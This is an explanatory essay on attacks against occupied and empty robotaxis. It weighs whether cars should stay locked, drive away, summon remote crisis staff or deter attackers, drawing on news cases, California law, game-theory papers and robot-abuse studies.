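Locked doors would give riders little protection against a gun. None of the known attackers shot at an occupied robotaxi, but if one did, holding the car still would make its riders easier to hit. An attacker with a gun could also learn from the news that the car will not move while he stands beside it. The rule's good record so far depends on who has chosen to attack, and future attackers could be more dangerous.

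### How near is too near

Waymo could shorten some attacks without moving a car towards or past anyone. Fulop's car left once the man had stepped far enough away. But Amina Green's car remained stalled after the two men blocking it moved aside, and drove on after she pressed the support button, according to KQED. If it had left as soon as the men moved, she would have got away sooner at no extra risk to them.

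Waymo does not appear to have published how much space a car needs around it before it sets off. Requiring only a short distance would let riders get away sooner but leave little margin if the attacker rushed back. A man two metres away who runs at 5 metres per second reaches the car in 0.4 seconds. In that time, a car accelerating from rest at 2 m/s² moves only 16 centimetres and reaches less than 2 mph. It could then stop almost at once, provided that its sensors were still detecting him.

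## The case for driving passengers away from an attacker

The Star points out that a taxi driver would have driven away from the man who attacked the Waymo carrying Doug Fulop. "This can't be the policy to be trapped there," Fulop said. The argument is that a company that removes the driver has to replace everything the driver did for passengers, including getting them out of danger. Accepting this argument does not mean wanting a robotaxi to run anyone over.

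### What a driver does besides driving

One rider who encountered a man with a knife wished for a driver who would speed away. Other riders wanted less than that, and the two women below could have been helped without driving at anyone. When a carload of young men followed Stephanie's Waymo, a human driver could have taken another route instead of leading them to her home. She was scared and did not know how to redirect the car. On another night, at about 2 a.m., two quarrelling drivers blocked a junction and threw things out of their cars in front of a Waymo carrying Madelline, a restaurant server. Her car waited for the road to clear, while a human driver might have turned off, according to The Washington Post.

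Phil Koopman bases the argument on responsibility. He told Gazetteer SF that human drivers "are the captain of the ship" and have to deal with anything that can happen to it. If a company replaces the driver with a computer that can only navigate traffic, he asks, who is the real captain? As he understands Waymo's position, its remote operators are not there to deal with riders' personal safety either.

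A driver or other crew member on board also shares the passengers' danger, and so has a personal reason to escape that a support worker on the phone lacks. In 1829, people attacked Goldsworthy Gurney's steam carriage as it took passengers from London to Bath, and they wounded its stoker, according to The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car*.

Companies may have a financial reason to keep the car stationary during an attack. Koopman observes that a rider's personal safety is not as clear-cut an insurance case as a pedestrian's broken leg. A company can expect to pay if its car hits a pedestrian, but if a stranger attacks a rider in a stationary car, it can blame the stranger. Waymo's caution may be entirely sincere, but a company that considered only its likely costs would probably choose the same rule.

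None of this requires bringing back human drivers. Amina Green and Madelline still preferred Waymo to ordinary ride-hailing because some human drivers had made them uncomfortable. Stephanie was less sure and thought she might be safer at night with somebody else in the car.

### Four ways to leave

A car can leave an attacker in ways that carry very different risks for the people outside. The table starts with the least dangerous.

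| Way of leaving | Contact with people | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing | None | A clear road behind, or room to turn round |
| Driving through a gap | None | Enough width, and sometimes crossing a red light |
| Creeping forward | None if everyone steps aside | Attackers who give way |
| Pushing through | Almost certain | A judgement that the rider's danger justifies the harm |

Waymo's cars can already manoeuvre to avoid contact. The passenger safety plan in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed with California's regulator, describes a car that detects an emergency scene from a distance and makes a multi-point turn to get away. Remote staff can also help a car route around an obstruction. The plan covers vandalism by hostile people, but its example of driving away from danger is an emergency scene rather than an attack.

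Reversing works best if the attacker is in front of the car and slow to react. Suppose he stands a distance d away when the car starts reversing with acceleration a, and he takes a time τ to react before chasing it at speed v. Once he is running, the gap between them at time t is d + vτ + ½at² − vt. The gap is smallest when t = v/a, at d + vτ − v²/2a. If he runs at 5 m/s and the car accelerates at 2 m/s², he will catch it if he reacts instantly, unless he starts more than 6.25 metres away. If he hesitates for one second, the car will escape if he starts more than 1.25 metres away.

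Reversing a short distance gains only a few seconds, because the attacker can keep running after the car. To escape, the car needs a long stretch of empty road behind it or room to turn round, and in city traffic it often has neither. Somebody may also be standing behind it.

Driving through a gap takes the car close to people. A robotaxi is about two metres wide, so it needs a gap of about four metres to stay one metre from people on both sides. It could make such gaps more common by stopping farther behind the vehicle ahead at traffic lights, which would leave it room to steer out. That would lengthen each queue by a few metres and put nobody at risk.

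A robotaxi at the front of a queue may have to cross a red light to escape an attack. Its company could ask regulators to allow this when the junction is empty. Smith and Wansley explain in *Regulating Robotaxis* that a 2024 California law lets police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Without an agreed exception, the owner of a car that crossed on red could receive such a notice, even if a human driver in the same position would probably not have been fined.

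A car creeping forward at 1 mph could usually stop short of anyone its sensors could see. If it takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 m/s², it stops within about 11 centimetres. But someone who fell under a wheel could still be killed. Creeping also works only if people believe the car may not stop. Once enough videos show that it always does, a determined attacker will stay in front of it.

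Waymo staff can ask people to move by playing a message through the car's outside speakers that says, "I'm planning to move but need more space. Can you back up please?" They can also play a more forceful message telling people to stop because the authorities are on their way. The polite message might clear a path through a friendly crowd, but it seems very unlikely to have worked on Fulop's attacker.

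Pushing through means accepting that the car will probably hit someone. Suppose that a rider in Sherman Watson's position has a one in 50 chance of serious injury if the car stays, and that driving off with a man on the bonnet has a one in ten chance of seriously injuring him. Both figures are guesses, but with these odds, even if driving off always saved the rider, it would cause five serious injuries for each one it prevented. If the attackers were setting the car on fire, the rider's chance of death might be well over half, and driving off would do less harm than staying.

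The balance also depends on how much the attacker's safety should count. Someone who gave an injury to the attacker one-tenth the weight of an injury to the rider would favour driving off even in the first example, by two to one. People may therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the vehicle should push through. But the attacker's guilt does not reduce the risk to onlookers, whose safety should count in full.

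The two methods that avoid contact would have helped in some, but not most, of the 11 known attacks since 2024 on Waymos carrying riders. Robert Moreno's car had a blocked view. In three cases people climbed on the car, and in at least two others a group surrounded it. The car might have had a clear way out in at most five others: the July 2024 standoff, Green's ride, the knife incident, Fulop's ride, and the ride of the three women whose taxi vandals spray-painted. Watson's car might also have escaped if it had reversed along the empty road before the first man grabbed its bumper.

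### A trained crisis team

Koopman doubts that call-centre staff could rescue riders by driving a car remotely. He told Gazetteer SF that by the time a random employee had worked out what was happening, it would probably be too late to act. He thinks a small team of highly skilled crisis specialists, with full driving control in an emergency, might do better.

His doubt applies to an attack as brief as the one with the knife. But Fulop and Watson both reached support staff while still under attack, and the staff declined to move the car. Slow reactions were not the main obstacle in those two cases, because a faster team following the same policy would also have left the riders where they were.

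Waymo already gives some staff a little of the power Koopman has in mind. In "very limited circumstances", its event response agents can remotely reposition a car at very low speed over a very short distance, for example from a freeway lane to the shoulder. The Autopian's *Creeps block a Waymo driverless taxi to harass woman inside* reports that Waymo's roadside teams may also drive a car with its ordinary controls, but they have to reach it first.

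Full remote control would be a much bigger step. If the video reaches the driver half a second late, a car reversing at 5 mph is more than a metre beyond where the driver sees it. The car's software would therefore still have to be able to brake for anyone in its path, even during an escape. That would stop a remote driver from pushing through a crowd unless the company built in an override.

Staffing such a team would be fairly cheap. Waymo provided more than 450,000 trips a week in January 2026. If one trip in 10,000 led to an emergency call, the team would receive about 45 calls a week. Keeping two specialists on duty around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, which would require eight or nine full-time employees. Two specialists might struggle during a riot or on the Fourth of July, when many calls could arrive at once. The team would also see so few real attacks that its members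 would have to learn mostly from simulations.

Responsibility is a harder problem than cost. Koopman thinks the industry is not ready to settle who would be responsible for a remote driver's decisions in an emergency. A taxi driver who hits someone while escaping can explain what he saw and feared, but a remote driver would have been watching through cameras from a safe room, and would have to justify a decision made on a stranger's behalf.

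Survey research offers some support for keeping a person in charge. Duarte, Shiomi, Vinel and Cooney concluded in *Robot Self-defense* (2022) that robots can use force on human attackers to defend victims. In a 2023 follow-up, they found that people would prefer a competent, remotely operated robot that tries to help. But people judging a survey scenario already know who the attacker is and who needs defending, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would feel if a robotaxi injured someone by mistake.

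### Giving riders a control of their own

Riders would be quicker to take over than any remote team because they are already in the car. Green told The Autopian that she could sit in the driver's seat to give the "illusion of control", or in the back, where the windows are tinted. Waymo does not let riders drive. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, and Tesla designed its Cybercab without them too, so a rider in either could not take over even if allowed to.

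Letting the rider drive might make things worse. Being drunk is a good reason to take a robotaxi, so the rider may be unfit to drive. A frightened person in an unfamiliar driving seat might also hit the accelerator with someone in front of the car.

Giving riders smaller powers is less risky. Under Waymo's plan, riders in danger may get a prompt on the car's screen or in the app that lets them sound the horn or report an urgent need for support. Yet Watson could not sound the horn in May 2026, according to Barmann. The prompt may never have appeared, or he may have been unable to find it while two men were breaking the glass. An emergency control should stay in the same place throughout the trip and be easy to use in a panic.

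Waymo could add a button that riders press to ask the car to leave as soon as it has a clear path. Pressing it would not make the car move towards anyone, so a rider who did so out of impatience could do little harm. The button might have helped Green, whose car stayed put after the men had moved aside. It would also have given Stephanie a simple way to go somewhere other than home, if Waymo had set it to send the car to a busy public place or a police station.

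### What the law lets a driver or a company do

The Autopian asks whether a robotaxi may endanger attackers to protect its occupants, and whether the legal standards for human self-defence can reasonably apply to a machine. It also asks how dangerous a situation must be before the car acts, and whether a human should be involved in the decision. It argues that society should answer these questions instead of leaving them to companies that focus on profit.

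A vehicle that reverses away or leaves through a gap avoids most of the legal difficulty, because neither manoeuvre is a use of force. Creeping towards someone might be a threat of force, and pushing through people is plainly a use of it.

Section 694 of California's Penal Code lets anyone defend another person, even a stranger, who is about to be injured, with resistance "sufficient to prevent the offense". The defender must reasonably believe that the danger is imminent and that force is necessary, and may use no more force than is reasonable. Deadly force, which can include driving a car at someone, generally requires a reasonable fear of death or great bodily injury. A taxi driver could therefore have a good defence for using the car to push past a man who was breaking in with a knife, but probably not past one who was painting the doors.

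A company that writes its rule in advance is in a weaker legal position than a person under attack, because self-defence law looks at what the defender reasonably believed at the time, and a programmer decides months earlier without seeing anyone involved. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the California Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man whose trap gun had shot a teenager breaking into his garage. The court reasoned that a person on the spot may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, but that deadly mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion". It also worried that children, firefighters or police officers might set one off.

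The company has a stronger case than the owner of the trap gun, which guarded an unoccupied garage and fired at whoever opened the door. A robotaxi protects the people inside it and can observe what an attacker does. But the court's concern about innocent people still applies, because the software might mistake a rescuer for an attacker. Having a remote specialist watch the scene and decide whether to drive away would partly address that concern, which is another argument for Koopman's crisis team.

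Riders may have a legal claim if the company does too little to protect them. California's Civil Code requires businesses that carry passengers for pay to use "the utmost care and diligence" for their passengers' safety. In *Lopez v. Southern California Rapid Transit District* (1985), the state's Supreme Court held that a bus operator had a duty to protect passengers from assaults by other passengers. Extending that duty to cover attackers outside the vehicle would not be a large step.

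It is less certain that courts would treat a robotaxi company like a bus operator. Smith and Wansley write that regulators often treat taxi companies as common carriers (businesses that must serve the public at large) or something close to them. California licenses robotaxi companies as charter-party carriers, but that category includes both common carriers and companies that serve customers under individual contracts, so the licence alone does not settle which kind they are. Even if a court applied the highest duty of care, it would still have to decide whether leaving or staying was the more careful choice. Waymo could reply that there have been no reports of a rider being seriously injured behind its locked doors.

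A manufacturer could face product liability claims whether its robotaxi stays put or drives away from an attacker. California courts may ask whether a design's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with a feasible alternative. A criminal's involvement does not automatically excuse the manufacturer if it could have foreseen the crime, and after 11 attacks on riders, Waymo would struggle to argue that another was unforeseeable. An injured rider could therefore argue that the car should have reversed along an empty road. But bystanders in California have also been able to sue over defective products since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), so a passer-by hit by an escaping car could bring a similar case. Either plaintiff might first have to show that a robotaxi ride counts as a product, since Waymo sells trips rather than cars.

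A robotaxi designed to drive away only when it can avoid hitting anyone gives the rider weaker grounds to sue and seldom injures a passer-by.

California's Public Utilities Commission already requires each driverless carrier to describe how it will respond to unsafe situations inside and outside the car, "such as hostile individuals". On 14 August, four weeks after Watson's story became public, Huneycutt approved Waymo's latest plan on the commission's behalf (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

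The approval is weak evidence that the commission endorses holding still. Its staff only checked whether the plan met existing requirements, which tell a company to describe its response but don't prescribe one. In May, staff had asked Waymo for more detail on children travelling alone and on rider safety during operational disruptions. Two San Diego transport bodies protested against the plan, but their objections concerned blocked transit routes, taxi drivers' livelihoods and local control. According to Huneycutt, broader policy matters belong in a separate rulemaking that is still open. Riders who want a right to escape could argue for it there, although the Department of Motor Vehicles handles questions about how the car drives.

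### Provoking a car into hurting someone

The most serious objection to driving passengers away is that people could exploit a car that moves when threatened. An attacker could make a car reverse towards a cyclist, or bang on one side to make it swerve towards someone on the other. Someone seeking compensation could deliberately stand in its way. One reader of The Autopian wondered whether a thief with a stolen phone could get into a robotaxi and use it as a weapon.

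The objection to pushing through is close to decisive if the software makes the decision alone. Somebody can imitate any pattern that the software treats as an attack, and the more force the car is allowed to use, the more harm a successful imitation can do. Creeping has the same weakness in a milder form.

The objection is much weaker when the car leaves along a clear path. If a prankster provoked it into leaving, the car would check its surroundings and reverse slowly, as it does in an ordinary three-point turn, and it would stop if a cyclist approached from behind. The car would not need to decide whether an attack was under way, because backing away from a harmless person might puzzle them but would not hurt them.

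Some danger remains, because a car can lose track of somebody close to it, as a Cruise robotaxi did in 2023. A company could reduce that danger by allowing an escape only if the car's sensors are working, nobody is touching the car, and the software can account for everyone it has recently detected nearby. If the car lost track of anyone, it would have to stop.

Attackers could also exploit those conditions. One who knew them could keep the car from leaving just by holding a hand on the bumper, and two people could block both ends. The rule would still help riders whose attackers were alone, careless or unfamiliar with it, and trapping a car would be harder than it is now, when a person only has to stand in front of it.

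When a rider cannot be helped any other way, the remaining choice is between waiting and forcing a way out with the car. Waiting is usually better while the doors and windows hold. If attackers are about to reach the rider or have set the car on fire, a trained employee with a live view should be able to move the car slowly, even with people close by, after warning them through the speakers. A company that gave its staff this power would have to publish the conditions for using it and report every use to the regulator, so outsiders could judge whether staff were using it too readily.

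## The case for deterring attackers

Supporters of deterrence want to prevent attacks, whereas remote drivers and escape buttons help riders only after an attack has begun. They argue that people learn to exploit a machine that always gives way, and will keep doing so until they face a consequence, such as a fine, a lawsuit or the embarrassment of a loud alarm.

### The yielding game

The best-known version of the argument comes from a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, compares a road crossing to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. His players are a pedestrian and an approaching car. The pedestrian chooses whether to cross or wait, and the driver chooses whether to yield or keep going. Both want to save time, but the pedestrian has far more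 to lose in a collision. In outline, the payoffs are:

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | Pedestrian saves time, car loses some | Collision, the worst result for both |
| **Pedestrian waits** | Both lose time | Car saves time, pedestrian loses some |

The game between a pedestrian and a car has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither player would gain by changing only its own choice. Either the pedestrian crosses and the car yields, or the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going. On most streets today the pedestrian waits, even with the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. If a company programs its car to always yield, the pedestrian does better by crossing every time.

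Suppose that waiting to cross delays a pedestrian by 10 seconds, and that she would accept a delay of a million seconds (about 12 days) to avoid a collision. She should wait if the chance of a collision is above one in 100,000. A human driver she doesn't know may well pose that much risk, but she will cross in front of a driverless car if she trusts it to stop.

Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three futures that Millard-Ball thought possible. Pedestrians might take over city centres, people might keep driving themselves to avoid delays, or cities might adopt a policy of deterrence, restraining pedestrians with fines, fences and liability for accidents.

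Millard-Ball had not tested his theory when UC Santa Cruz profiled him. The theory also assumes that people can tell which cars are driverless, as The Drive points out. In 2016, Volvo planned to leave its first self-driving cars unmarked so that other drivers would not bully them. A Waymo with an empty driver's seat and sensors on its roof would be much harder to disguise.

An attacker also has a different goal from Millard-Ball's pedestrian, who leaves as soon as she has crossed. The men who blocked Amina Green's car wanted to keep it there. Millard-Ball's game explains why they could stop the car safely, but it doesn't account for that motive.

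Michieli and Badia (2018) assign their own numerical payoffs to a similar game in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*. A cyclist reaches a zebra crossing as a car approaches, and can ride across, get off and walk, or yield. With these payoffs, the cyclist rides in front of a human driver about 6% of the time and otherwise yields, but always rides in front of a driverless car, which always stops.

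Michieli and Badia then imposed a 15-point fine on anyone who crossed out of turn, and found that the cyclist would yield and the car would drive on. But they also raised the cyclist's reward for yielding, since yielding was now the lawful choice. The table shows what the cyclist earns when the car stops, to separate the two changes.

| Cyclist's choice | No fine | Fine alone | Fine and higher reward |
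|---|---|---|---|
| Ride | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Walk | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Yield | 3 | 3 | 15 |

With the fine alone, a cyclist would still earn more by riding in front of a car that always stops than by yielding. The fine would have to exceed 17 points to change the cyclist's choice. The researchers also assumed that every offender pays. If police caught only one in ten, the fine would have to exceed 170 points.

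### Whether a car needs a small threat of its own

A robot that stops for everyone in its path may hardly move at all, a related difficulty that roboticists call the freezing robot problem. In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) modelled how a car and a pedestrian might settle who goes first. In their game, Sequential Chicken, the two approach the same point along lines of squares, each moving one or two squares every turn. Whoever slows down loses time, but if neither slows down enough, they collide and both receive a large penalty.

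A computer solves the game backwards from the collision point. In the solution, each player becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but there is always a small chance that neither will. That risk gives the pedestrian a reason to let the car pass.

The smaller the penalty, the more often the car has to keep going to make yielding worthwhile for the pedestrian. If, in a single turn, yielding delays the pedestrian by T seconds and the penalty is as bad as a delay of C seconds, the pedestrian gains by yielding only if the car keeps going with a probability above T/C. If T is two seconds and the penalty is a crash as bad as a million-second delay, the car has to keep going only slightly more than two times in a million. If the penalty is a mild fright as bad as a three-second delay, the car has to keep going more than two times in three.

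No company could advertise a policy of occasionally hitting people, so Camara and Fox (2022) looked at intruding on personal space instead. A car that comes uncomfortably close imposes a small penalty without touching anyone, and it can do so often enough to make the threat credible.

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) ran the first test of Sequential Chicken with a real driverless vehicle. They asked 27 volunteers to cross its path 20 times each. The vehicle travelled at no more than 0.2 metres per second, less than half a mile per hour, and the volunteers had to place a foot on every floor tile, which slowed them too. When a collision looked possible, the software chose between full and half speed using the model's probabilities. The volunteers knew that an operator on board could stop the vehicle.

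The pedestrians won 57% of the contested moments. That figure is a poor estimate of how often they would win on a street, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after each pedestrian win and farther away after each loss, which pushed the results towards an even split.

The volunteers' choices best fitted a crash penalty equal to three seconds of delay, although the vehicle's software had assumed 100 seconds. People would surely give up more than three seconds to avoid a real crash. The volunteers may have trusted the operator to prevent one, or may have been avoiding the discomfort of a near miss.

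The operator had to make three emergency stops. The volunteers involved all said afterwards that they had deliberately tested the operator and would have been less aggressive without the operator's protection. Their accounts directly support the claim that people act more aggressively when they know a vehicle will stop, though there were only three incidents.

Penalising people by moving into their personal space might help a delivery robot get through a busy pavement, but it would do much less against attackers, since a man climbing onto a car's bonnet is already willing to be close to it. Creeping towards people also brings back the danger of running over someone the sensors have lost. Any penalty for attackers should come from something other than the car's movement.

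### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters an attack if the attacker believes that p × C > G, where p is the chance that he receives the penalty, C is the loss it would cause him, and G is what he gains from the attack. A drunk or enraged attacker may not consider the penalty at all.

In the formula, doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling its size. In practice, the chance seems to matter more. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment.

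A man has egged Waymos in Denver at least 30 times, and p × C has so far been close to zero for him. Police have pictures of him and have identified his car, but the district attorney's office does not believe he committed a crime, "because there was no damage". According to Tangermann, the office is nevertheless collecting evidence of possible damage and will work with the City Attorney's Office to find a legal way to stop him.

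Suppose each egging of a Waymo car is worth $20 to an attacker, and a conviction would cost him $500 in fines and lost time. He would stop if he thought the chance of a conviction was above 4% per egging. If Waymo reported only one egging in four, about one in six reported cases would have to end in a conviction to deter him.

Making him pay for the cleaning would deter him much less. Cleaning costs about $67 per egging, so if a court made him pay for one egging in ten, he would pay an average of $6.70 each time. Compensation by itself deters people only if nearly everyone who causes damage has to pay.

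The risk of conviction grows with repeated attacks. At a 4% risk per egging, someone would have about a 71% chance of at least one conviction after 30 eggings. Repeat attackers account for most known attacks on robotaxis since 2024, so even a modest police effort could stop many of them.

### Damage and detention

San Francisco's prosecutors had an easier task than Denver's because their cases involved lasting damage. According to the San Francisco District Attorney (2024), each of the 17 alleged tyre slashings in the Tenderloin caused more than $400 of damage. California can treat vandalism as a felony when the damage reaches $400. The accused pleaded not guilty, and the court refused bail.

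Walker Reed Quinn, the man charged over four attacks in 2025, already had a pending felony case over a Waymo damaged earlier. If the allegations are true, that case did not deter him. The San Francisco District Attorney planned to ask the court to hold him until his trial. Detention prevents attacks by the person detained, whether or not that person fears punishment, but it does not show that anyone else was deterred.

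Prosecutors in both cities began with the damage to the car, which is a poor measure of the harm to people. Two men can trap a rider for several minutes without damaging the car, while someone who breaks a sensor on an empty car may face a felony charge. Laws against vandalism therefore deter damage to cars more strongly than harm to people.

Other offences fit better. California defines false imprisonment as the unlawful violation of another person's liberty, and it can be a felony if the offender uses violence or menace. A prosecutor could argue that men who deliberately trap a rider commit false imprisonment, although the men might reply that the rider was free to get out. Colorado prohibits tampering with someone's property to cause inconvenience or annoyance, and it also prohibits obstructing a street. Neither offence requires damage, so a Denver prosecutor might be able to use them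 against the man with the eggs.

A legislature could also write an offence specifically for driverless vehicles. It would have to exclude people who cross slowly, stop to help or block a car by accident, and could do so by punishing only those who deliberately keep obstructing a vehicle after a clear warning. Waymo's staff can already play a message asking people to move, and the car's cameras could record whether they did. The law could still be misused against peaceful protesters, like those who put cones on cars in 2023, so the penalty for a short obstruction should be small.

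### Experiments on harassment

To study how people treat driverless cars, researchers have used cars with a hidden driver. In Moore, Currano and colleagues' *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020), the driver of an ordinary car wore a costume that looked like a car seat. The car had a fake lidar and signs reading "Driverless Vehicle", and interviews suggested that most pedestrians believed it was driverless.

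According to a companion abstract, the team recorded ten cases of harassment, ranging from playful to aggressive, in five studies across three countries over four years. The researchers called the behaviour "griefing", an online gaming term for deliberately spoiling someone else's game, because much of it was not meant to be violent or demeaning.

The ten cases show that people will harass a car they believe is empty, even when there is no commercial service to protest against. They do not establish that seeing the driver would have stopped them. The researchers proposed design principles against griefing, but described these as speculative and offered them as a basis for discussion. They did not test whether cars that followed the principles would be harassed less.

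They also left open how long the behaviour would take to subside by itself. If people harass driverless cars mainly because they are new, attacking them will become less rewarding as they become familiar, and heavy penalties may be unnecessary. If people are instead learning that the cars always yield, attacks will become more common. Avride said its robots attracted attention in Philadelphia because they were new there, which supports the first view. The Denver eggings fit neither view well, since the man has continued for months and may have a grievance about his work.

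*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) describes an attempt to prevent attacks on the researchers' robot in a Japanese shopping mall, where children had obstructed, insulted, kicked and punched it. The researchers combined a statistical model of when abuse was likely with a simulation of how pedestrians move, so that the robot could predict abuse and leave before it started. Children then abused it less often. This is good evidence that avoidance reduces abuse, but little evidence about deterrence, because the children faced no penalty.

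A follow-up study suggests why trying to deter a robot's attackers with a dramatic reaction might backfire. For *Why Do Children Abuse Robots?* (2016), Nomura, Kanda and colleagues interviewed 23 children aged five to nine who had seriously abused the robot. Most had done it because they were curious about how the robot would react or because they enjoyed it. About half believed the robot could perceive the abuse. If the robot cries out, such children may enjoy abusing it more.

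A robot's pleas deter some polite adults. Horstmann and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers to switch off a small humanoid robot, which begged some of them not to. Of the 43 who heard the plea, 13 left it on. But the volunteers had no wish to hurt the robot, and most still switched it off.

A robot might do better by appealing to onlookers. In *Prompting Prosocial Human Interventions in Response to Robot Mistreatment* (2020), Connolly and colleagues had an actor mistreat a robot in front of 30 participants. Other robots in the room either looked sad or did not react. Participants were more likely to step in when the other robots looked sad, although both groups reported similar empathy for the mistreated robot.

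That result should be applied to the street only with great care. Nobody in the laboratory risked serious injury, but a bystander who told an attacker to leave a Waymo alone in July 2024 suffered a fractured skull. A company that designed a car to draw strangers into a confrontation would share responsibility if one of them got hurt. It would be safer to ask onlookers to call the police and keep their distance.

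### Alarms, voices and lights

An alarm penalizes an attacker immediately, without police or a court. It can startle him, attract witnesses and make him fear that help is coming. At night, lights can have some of the same effects and make his face easier to record. A staff member's voice may work even better, because it shows the attacker that someone is watching and can respond to his actions.

How well these measures work depends on who is nearby. An alarm on an empty street at midnight may summon nobody. Witnesses were cheering during the attacks in Chinatown in 2024 and the Marina in 2025, and an alarm would probably have entertained them more. It might also have frightened any riders inside the vehicles.

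Alarms can also make an attacker angrier. If an enraged attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, an alarm must drive away more than nine people for each one it enrages to reduce total harm, because enraging one adds nine times the harm that driving one away prevents. Nobody knows the true ratio, and it is probably worse for men like Doug Fulop's attacker, who was already furious at the car, than for teenagers looking for a laugh.

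Alarms would also go off at many harmless people. A car that sounded one whenever someone leaned on it would annoy the whole street, and people would soon ignore it, as they often ignore ordinary car alarms. The car could instead start with a calm spoken warning and use a louder sound only if the person stayed. Riders should also be able to sound the horn themselves, which Sherman Watson could not do.

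### Recording and lawsuits

Cameras make a later penalty more likely, but they do not stop an attack. The cars filmed all 17 alleged tyre slashings in the Tenderloin, and an earlier attack in which someone knifed the tyres of one Waymo in a convoy of three. The footage helped the prosecution but evidently did not prevent further slashings. All 17 took place within three days, before any court could act.

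Research on fixed cameras is more encouraging. Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019) reviewed 40 years of studies in *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* and found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them. The effect was strongest in car parks and was not significant for violent crime. If robotaxi cameras work the same way, they may discourage some vandals but will do little to protect riders from violence. The comparison is loose because every Waymo already carries cameras, and attackers can cover them or their own faces.

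Recording attackers also reduces the privacy of everyone else in the street. A fleet of robotaxis films thousands of people who have done nothing wrong, and police may want the footage for crimes unrelated to the cars. In 2023, 404 Media reported that Serve Robotics had given Los Angeles police video from a delivery robot that two men had tried to steal. Using a robot's camera to catch someone stealing the robot is easier to defend than keeping the rest of the day's video in case it becomes useful.

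A company could reduce the intrusion by deleting most footage quickly and saving only the minutes around a reported attack. It should also give riders access to footage of attacks on them. Waymo refused to give Watson this footage, which makes it hard to present the cameras as protection for passengers.

Companies can also sue attackers. In 2024 Waymo sued two people, including the person accused of slashing tyres in the Tenderloin. A civil claim has a lower standard of proof than a prosecution and can cover lost business as well as repairs, but the company can collect only what the attacker has. Someone with no savings has almost nothing to fear from a $100,000 judgment that would seriously threaten a software engineer, so lawsuits are likely to deter the people who already have the most to lose.

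Companies have reasons not to pursue some attackers. Serve does not usually call the police over vandalism, partly because its business depends on public goodwill. That may be sensible when someone kicks a robot, but if attackers hear about it, all of them will think punishment is less likely.

### Organised attacks on a fleet

The yielding game has one pedestrian and one car. *A game-theoretic analysis of DoS attacks on driverless vehicles* (Shah and Nagaraja, 2019) considers an organised group that tries to disable a whole delivery fleet by stopping vehicles at many points in a city. A DoS (denial of service) attack makes a system unavailable.

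In the simulation, the attacker chooses where to station its people and the vehicles choose their routes. Both sides can then change their approach. The simulation uses real courier records for London and Beijing, and combines real road maps with artificial delivery records for eight other cities. In the London simulation, each successful attack delays a vehicle by ten minutes.

With 30 attack units in London, the most damaging plan made 70% of deliveries late when vehicles took the shortest routes. None were late when the vehicles partly randomised their routes, but those vehicles spent longer on the road, and the attacker could switch to a plan that worked better against random routes. Across the ten cities, Shah and Nagaraja concluded that attackers have the advantage in most cases, and that some road networks would need rebuilding to withstand them.

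Their model may exaggerate the attackers' advantage because it assumes that vehicles do not share information about where attacks are succeeding. A company such as Waymo knows at once which of its cars have stopped and could reroute the others.

The model also leaves out the police, which matters because an organised campaign needs people to attack repeatedly. If each attack carried a 1% chance of arrest, someone who stopped 20 vehicles in a day would have about an 18% chance of being arrested. If 30 people each did this, five or six would be arrested on average. Some campaigners would accept arrest because it can bring publicity, but few groups could sustain such losses for long. Deterrence may therefore work better against a planned campaign than against someone who attacks once in anger without thinking ahead.

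### Testing whether deterrents work

The evidence supports parts of the case for deterrence. People harass vehicles they believe are driverless, and some act more aggressively when they know a vehicle will stop. Police can use a car's cameras to build a case against a repeat attacker, and a court can jail him. But none of the experiments above measured whether an alarm, a recorded warning or the threat of prosecution reduced attacks on vehicles in traffic.

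Comparing the number of attacks before and after a company adds an alarm could be misleading. Attacks come in bursts, and a company is most likely to add an alarm during one, so the number would probably fall afterwards even if the alarm had no effect.

A company could get a better answer by fitting a deterrent to half of its cars at random. If people attacked Waymo's cars once per million miles and the fleet drove 4 million miles a week, each half would suffer about two attacks a week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction, Waymo would need to record roughly 150 attacks on the unmodified cars, which would take about a year and a half. Repeat attackers would lengthen the trial, because one person can account for many of the incidents in either group. If attackers could not tell which cars had the deterrent and avoided them all, the trial would also miss the benefit to the unmodified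 cars.

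## The case for keeping machines away from likely attacks

Withdrawing cars from places where attacks are likely means nobody can trap or burn them there, while alarms and prosecutions may or may not prevent attacks. A mall robot in Japan that learned to avoid abusive children offers some experimental support for withdrawal. Supporters of this approach also want companies to deal with the grievances behind attacks.

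### Robot destruction as protest

*Robot Vandalism* (2026), a University of Birmingham paper, draws on sociological theories to argue that some attacks on robots are political, in that they express anger or serve a purpose in a wider struggle. According to the paper, researchers who study how people treat robots mostly regard vandalism as senseless or immoral. Its three cases are the Waymos burned in Los Angeles in 2025, a security robot in San Francisco in 2017 and a hitchhiking robot in Philadelphia in 2015.

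The San Francisco SPCA, an animal charity, hired a Knightscope K5 security robot to patrol outside its building, near where homeless people had been camping. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021) recounts that a group of people covered the robot in barbecue sauce and wrapped it in a tarp. The charity said it wanted to protect staff and visitors from crime, but critics thought it was using the robot to drive homeless people away. The charity withdrew the robot after the city threatened fines for operating it on the pavement without a permit.

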